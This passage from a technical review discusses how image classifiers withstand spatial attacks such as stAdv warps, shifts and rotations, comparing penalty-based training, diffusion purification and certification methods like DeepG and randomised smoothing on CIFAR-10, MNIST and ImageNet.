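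The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with and without the penalty. In the last two columns, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both the training noise and stAdv. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training noise | Clean, without | Clean, with | stAdv, without | stAdv, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 88.5% | 85.2% | 0.8% | 34.4% |
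| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 82.8% | 72.9% | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| ImageNette, L2 | 88.9% | 85.2% | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 60.9% | 51.5% | 1.8% | 5.1% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 with L2 noise is large relative to the three-point loss in clean accuracy, but the other rows are less favourable. Combining the penalty with PAT at a bound of 0.5 raised accuracy under stAdv from 5.8% to 44.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, although accuracy under L∞ noise fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. At a bound of 1.0, the combination slightly lowered accuracy under stAdv.

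### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

A different approach leaves the classifier alone and repairs each picture before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds random noise ε to the incoming picture x:

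x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. A time setting, t*, determines α and therefore how much noise the program adds. At t* = 0.125, with the usual noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about a fifth of the range from black to white, which is enough to mask an attack of 8/255 while leaving the main shapes recognisable.

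Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures easier to tell apart, as measured by KL divergence. However, this doesn't guarantee that denoising recovers the original picture. They also bound the L2 distance between the cleaned picture and the original, but the bound includes the full L2 size of the attack, which is large even for a slight warp.

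Denoising should undo rough warps more easily than smooth ones. If stAdv has scrambled pixels along the outline of a dog, the result is an unlikely photograph. Noise hides the scrambled detail, and the diffusion model may redraw a clean outline. If the attacker has moved the whole dog two pixels to the left, the result looks as natural as the original, so the diffusion model has nothing to correct and no information about where the dog was. The same applies to many smooth bends. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports part of this reasoning for purifiers in general, reporting that purification rarely reverses a perturbation to recover the clean input and more often smooths it.

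Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure had to add more noise to counter stAdv than to counter pixel attacks. The best value of t*, which sets the amount of added noise, was 0.15 for stAdv, 0.1 for L2 attacks and 0.075 for L∞ attacks. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and t* = 0.125, DiffPure's accuracy was 88.2% on clean images, 70.0% under L∞ attacks and 55.0% under stAdv. They compared the stAdv result with PAT-self's 46.4% but left out PAT-AlexNet, which had reached 64.5% with a much lower clean accuracy.

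### Stronger attacks on purification

These figures depended on an attacker who could compute gradients through a long random process. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that errors in the solver weaken the attack. They instead computed gradients directly through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and averaged them over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy under L∞ noise fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) likewise concludes that the existing tests of DiffPure used weak attacks.

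Controlling the randomness can lower measured robustness further. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which the robustness of diffusion models fell to 16.8% once the attacker no longer faced random variation.

Lee and Kim's main experiments covered only noise, but *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) includes stAdv in its re-evaluation of DiffPure. With exact gradients, DiffPure had 12.9% accuracy under stAdv, compared with the 55.0% originally reported. Both studies used 512 test images, so chance can't explain the difference, although the classifiers behind the purifier were different. Networks trained on noise had 3% to 5% accuracy in the same comparison, so DiffPure kept only a small advantage over them on warps.

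*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* also proposes using the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The program adds noise to the picture and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible label. The label with the smallest prediction error wins. An optional first stage adjusts the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, to make it more likely under the model. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are far higher than any others under stAdv:

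| Defence | Clean | L∞ | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 87.5% | 40.6% | 12.9% |
| Adjustment, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 87.5% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 93.6% |
| Adjustment, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 89.5% |

These stAdv figures are hard to believe. The attack fooled the diffusion classifier on no additional pictures out of 512, and with the adjustment it fooled either classifier on only two. Yet L∞ noise cut the diffusion classifier's accuracy by more than half. The second row is just as odd, because a correction of 8/255 per pixel is far too small to move a displaced edge back. The warps may have been so weak that a slight adjustment restored the right label, or the search may have failed. The paper's main checks for misleading gradients used noise, so they don't show whether the search failed on warps.

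### Which defence does best

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks 16 CIFAR-10 defences on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It accepts only networks that always give the same output for the same input, which excludes DiffPure. Like UAR, it scores a network relative to one trained on the same attack. Elastic and stAdv were generally the hardest attacks to defend against. The best average score on stAdv was 50.35, from PAT, and the best on Elastic was 38.48, from an L∞-trained network with extra training data. PAT with the variation penalty had the best worst-case score, 3.30 out of 100.

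Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, simplified the penalty. They measured the largest distance between the logits of the original picture and those of a noisy version, and also tried a form that uses random noise and needs less computation. The table shows results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The elastic attack is at the medium strength from the 2023 revision of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, and the last column gives the share of pictures classified correctly under all 12 attacks in the test.

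| Training | Clean | stAdv | Elastic | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 91.1% | 0.8% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| L2 noise, attack-based penalty | 89.6% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 5.9% |
| L2 noise, random penalty | 88.3% | 26.2% | 46.8% | 6.2% |
| L∞ noise | 85.5% | 6.3% | 51.0% | 1.3% |
| L∞ noise, attack-based penalty | 83.2% | 19.5% | 49.8% | 5.5% |
| L∞ noise, random penalty | 78.0% | 42.3% | 49.2% | 8.4% |

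The penalties raised accuracy under stAdv by 13 to 36 points but barely changed accuracy under Elastic. If they made networks resistant to warps in general, both should have risen. They may help mainly against the rough local displacements that stAdv allows and Elastic's blur prevents, or they may weaken the attack. If the test kept stAdv's original smoothness penalty, a defence that shrinks the differences between logits would shift the attack's objective towards smoothness and away from fooling the network. A search without gradients, or one that rescales the logits, could distinguish between these explanations.

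An L2-trained network with a heavier attack-based penalty reached 48.2% accuracy under stAdv and 89.4% on clean pictures, compared with 2.1% and 91.2% without the penalty. This is the best result for a defender who can give up only a point or two of clean accuracy. PAT-AlexNet reached 64.5% under stAdv, but its clean accuracy is 71.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT with 200 attack steps, while Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used 20 for stAdv, so the newer defence had an easier test.

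Newer work on purification does not always include warps when it tests for unseen attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, compares defences against "unseen threats" using L1 and L2 noise. On CIFAR-10, its best version reaches 65.1% accuracy under L1 noise and 73.6% under L2 noise. Such results can't replace a test on warps, because DiffPure is much less accurate under stAdv than under L2 noise.

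## Proving that no allowed warp or rotation changes the answer

Like every other attack, grid search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it can miss a harmful rotation or shift that lies between two grid points.

A certificate is a proof that no transformation in the allowed range changes the network's answer on a particular picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a network has 76% accuracy under attack and 71% certified accuracy, its robust accuracy lies between 71% and 76%. A proof can fail because the method is too imprecise, even when no harmful transformation exists.

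Most methods first compute a simple region that contains every picture the attacker can produce. A program called a verifier then bounds the network's class scores over the whole region, and the proof succeeds if the correct class always has the highest score. The region usually also contains pictures that the attacker can't produce, which can make the proof fail.

### From a displacement limit to pixel intervals

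Ruoss and colleagues computed the first certificates for flow fields. In their main experiments, each sampling point may move at most δ pixels horizontally and δ vertically. They also handle the straight-line displacement limit that ADef uses.

Between four neighbouring pixels, bilinear interpolation has the form

A + B·v + C·w + D·v·w,

where v and w are the horizontal and vertical positions. With either position fixed, the value changes linearly with the other, so the highest and lowest values over a rectangle lie at its corners. A program can therefore find a pixel's exact range by checking a few points.

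Take a pixel with value 0.2 at the centre of this patch:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

With δ = 0.5, there are nine points to check. The highest value is 0.6, the average of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 1, at half a pixel right and half a pixel down. The lowest is 0.05, the average of 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, at half a pixel left and half a pixel up. The pixel's interval is therefore 0.05 to 0.6, almost nine times as wide as the interval that noise of 8/255 allows.

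If the image is greyscale and the flow field can be arbitrarily rough, every combination of pixel values within the intervals comes from some flow field, so the region contains only images that a warp can produce. In a colour image, one displacement sets all three channel values of a pixel at once, so the intervals also include combinations that no flow field can produce.

### Adding the smoothness constraint

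Intervals don't capture any link between neighbouring pixels. In an example from Ruoss and colleagues, a row has the values 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and δ is again 0.5. The second pixel, a, can take values from 0 to 0.25, and the third, b, from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose the correct label leads the other label by at least b − a − 0.125. The intervals allow a and b to both be 0.25, which lowers this bound to 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, so the proof fails.

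To reach that worst case, a has to sample half a pixel to the right while b samples half a pixel to the left. If the displacements of adjacent pixels may differ by at most γ = 0.25, no allowed field can do this. To use that fact, the verifier needs bounds that connect pixel values to displacements. With v and w for the horizontal displacements of a and b,

b = 0.5 + 0.5w and a ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v.

The lead is then at least

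0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v = 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w − v).

Since w is at least −0.5 and w − v is at least −0.25, the lead is at least 0.0625 and the proof succeeds. The lead's true minimum is 0.125. The proven bound is lower because a straight line can only approximate how a depends on v.

For real networks, Ruoss and colleagues solved the same kind of problem with linear programming. The table shows the share of 100 random test pictures that they certified on two small networks, using two verifiers. DeepPoly is fast and keeps linear bounds for every neuron. The slower verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents a ReLU network exactly, and was limited to five minutes per picture.

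| δ (pixels) | γ (pixels) | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, MILP | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no limit | 51% | 97% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 91% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | no limit | 0% | 76% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 32% | 88% | 27% | 53% |

These rates are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is 42.6%, lower than most of its MILP rates. If the rates are percentages of the pictures the network labels correctly, a rate of 70% corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 30%.

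A tighter smoothness limit raises the rates, but the certificate covers fewer warps. At γ = 0.01, displacements at opposite ends of a CIFAR-10 row can differ by at most about 0.3 pixels, so a half-pixel warp is close to a uniform shift.

The certified displacements are also small. With no limit on the roughness of the warp, the share of pictures certified with MILP on another MNIST network fell from 91% at 0.3 pixels to 5% at 0.9. By comparison, elastic attacks on ImageNet pictures use displacements of up to 16 pixels. The largest network Ruoss and colleagues certified was a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 108,000 neurons and 27.7% clean accuracy. With δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, they certified 89% of pictures, taking almost 20 minutes each on average.

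### Linear bounds over a range of angles

Even a 2-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture by almost 0.8 pixels, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for rotations. These methods use the fact that a single angle determines every pixel value. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the angle.

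One of their examples follows a single pixel of a handwritten digit as the rotation angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming finds the line that stays at or below all five points with the smallest average gap:

1.07 − 0.90φ.

This line may still rise above the true curve at an angle that nobody sampled. DeepG therefore computes a limit on how fast the difference between line and curve can change, called a Lipschitz bound. If the difference changes by at most 0.05 per degree, its value at the middle of a one-degree interval can be exceeded by at most 0.025 anywhere in that interval. The program keeps splitting the intervals with the highest possible values until it knows the maximum to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the line could be too high by up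 to 0.10, including a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers it to

0.97 − 0.90φ.

The lowered line is a valid bound at every angle in the range. The verifier receives a lower and an upper line for every pixel, all depending on the same φ.

Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the correctly labelled MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 7.1% using plain intervals. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, they certified 77.0%, compared with none using intervals. On CIFAR-10, they certified 87.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 28.4% using intervals.

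### Smoothing over shifts

Running a verifier through every layer becomes too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. It works like the voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues, but it also derives a certificate from the size of the majority.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applied this to shifts. Suppose a program draws random shifts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker first shifts the picture by a, a random shift of b brings the total to a + b, so the total shifts are centred on a instead of 0. If a is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, and the correct label keeps most of its votes.

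Let p_A be the correct label's share of the votes and p_B the largest share of any other label. The answer can't change as long as the attacker's shift is shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 12.8 pixels.

The program can only estimate the vote shares, so the certificate could be wrong. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With these settings, the longest shift they could certify was about 3.8σ, even if every copy got the correct label. That is about 76 pixels at σ = 20 and 114 pixels at σ = 30. On ImageNet, certified accuracy for shifts of up to 100 pixels was therefore 0% at σ = 20, while at σ = 30 it was 50.0%.

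Li and colleagues rounded shifts to whole pixels and filled the gaps with reflected image content. With black filling, content that leaves the frame is lost, so two shifts in a row need not equal one combined shift. There is a simpler method for an ordinary classifier. A range contains only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so an exhaustive grid search can test them all and prove that none changes the answer.

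### Why interpolation breaks the argument for rotation

The argument for shifts works only if two transformations in a row give the same result as one combined transformation. Rotations don't meet this condition because each one interpolates between pixels, so rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives different pixel values from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

Two half-pixel shifts can blur an edge that one full-pixel shift keeps sharp. Sampling the row 0, 0, 1, 1 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1, and doing so again gives 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1. Sampling the original row one full pixel to the right gives 0, 1, 1, 1.

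If an attacker submits a rotated picture and the program applies random rotations to it, the network receives pictures interpolated twice. The program never produces these pictures from the original, so the votes on the original don't guarantee how the network will classify them.

Li and colleagues avoid this by smoothing with pixel noise instead of random rotations. They rotate the picture to many angles across the allowed range and, at each angle, use noisy copies to certify a radius R, which means that no change with an L2 norm below R alters the answer. They then bound M, the largest L2 distance from the picture at any allowed angle to the picture at the nearest tested angle. If M is less than R, no allowed rotation changes the answer.

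The method resembles a grid search in which the result at each grid point also covers the points around it. To bound M, the program compares the pictures at a second, finer set of angles and uses a Lipschitz bound for the angles in between, without running the network again. The classification itself takes a lot of computation because the network classifies up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, although the program stops as soon as the result is clear. Certifying an ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

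### Smoothing over flow fields and their parameters

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, avoid repeated interpolation in a different way. They add the random change to the rotation angle, or to the pixel coordinates, and interpolate only once. For random angles drawn evenly between −λ and λ, the certificate covers rotations of up to

λ · (p_A − p_B).

With λ = 36 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers rotations of up to 28.8 degrees. Certified accuracy was 96.9% on MNIST for rotations of up to 30 degrees. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it was 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet.

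These figures assume that the attacker changes only the angle and that the program still has the original picture. An attacker who submits an already rotated picture forces a second interpolation, which the proof does not cover. Alfarra and colleagues say the results of Li's and Balunović's groups are not directly comparable because the threat models differ.

They also smooth over general flow fields, with a limit on the L2 norm of the whole field. At a limit of 2 pixels, certified accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. A uniform two-pixel shift of a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of 64, because all 1,024 pixels move, so a limit of 2 covers uniform shifts of only up to a sixteenth of a pixel.

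Proofs can cover larger warps when the warps are described by fewer parameters. Alfarra and colleagues built smooth ripples from eight numbers, the strengths of a few low-frequency waves. They obtained certified accuracies of 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 when the strengths had an L2 norm of at most 0.2. These ripples are closer to elastic warps than sub-pixel fields are, though the researchers concede that it is hard to tell which deformations the limit includes.

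### Faster proofs and larger networks

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens DeepG's bounds by replacing each line with several connected pieces. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) keep the single lines but compute them much faster. The best lower line always touches at least one sampled point, so their program, Super-DeepG, tries each point in turn and calculates the slope directly. A graphics processor can do this for all pixels at once.

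The extra speed makes it possible to divide the range of angles more finely. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, in steps of 6 degrees, the piecewise method certified 91 of 100 digits and Super-DeepG certified 86. With steps of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified 98, all the digits that the network labelled correctly. The robust accuracy for this network and sample is therefore known to be exactly 98%. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 for DeepG on an ordinary processor.

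On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.1% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Their network was trained for geometric certification and had a clean accuracy of 80.5%. On TinyImageNet, which is harder, they certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no geometric training. A network trained for certification had 13.0% certified accuracy and 26.0% clean accuracy.

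Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the linear bounds to movements of a camera viewing a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway. For sideways camera turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of MNIST pictures, 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the GTSRB traffic signs. For a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

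On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. Part of this fall comes from the bounds, which get looser as the range of angles grows. Cohen and colleagues' results with smaller steps suggest that dividing the range would certify more pictures. Durand and colleagues interpret these results as weaknesses in the networks, and they may be right, but the certificates alone do not establish this.

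### How far certificates lie below attacks

Li and colleagues used random draws and PGD to attack the same smoothed networks they certified. The table gives the lowest accuracy under these attacks, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| Dataset | Allowed change | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shifts up to 8 pixels | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
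| CIFAR-10 | Shifts up to 20 pixels | 4.2% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | Shifts up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| MNIST | Rotations up to 50° | 11.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations up to 10° | 65.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations up to 30° | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Rotations up to 30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

Certified accuracy is less than 1 point below attack-based accuracy on MNIST, 5 to 6 points below on CIFAR-10, and 7 to 19 points below on ImageNet. A stronger attack might narrow the gaps for rotation, where gradient-based search often gets stuck. The largest gap, for ImageNet shifts, depends partly on tuning, since setting σ to 40 raised certified accuracy from 50.0% to 55.4%.

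The smoothed network used to certify ImageNet predictions against rotations had a clean accuracy of 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. Under attack, the two were about equally accurate.

For DeepG, the gap varies much more. The CIFAR-10 rotation percentages are based on 74 correctly labelled pictures. Random search fooled the network on 8 and DeepG certified 65, leaving one undecided. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, the gap depended on how Balunović and colleagues had trained the network. The table gives shares of correctly labelled pictures, and the attack tried 100 random shifts.

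| Training | Withstood the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 96.0% | 46.5% |
| L∞ noise | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| L∞ noise and random shifts | 99.0% | 77.0% |

Training on noise as well as random shifts raised accuracy under attack by only 3 points, but it raised the share of images certified by 30. The region DeepG checks includes pictures that no shift produces, and these differ from real shifted pictures much as noisy ones do, so a network that tolerates noise is more likely to label them correctly. Pixel robustness therefore helps prove spatial robustness even where it adds little protection against the attack.

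The choice of verifier can matter even more. With displacements of up to 0.4 pixels and no limit on roughness, Ruoss and colleagues certified 6% of MNIST digits with DeepPoly and 89% with MILP, on the same network. They do not report attack success rates for these limits, but in one example their attack missed a harmful warp. It failed to fool a network on a digit with displacements of up to 0.3 pixels, but MILP could not certify the digit. Because the intervals and MILP are both exact for greyscale pictures, they concluded that a harmful flow field must exist.
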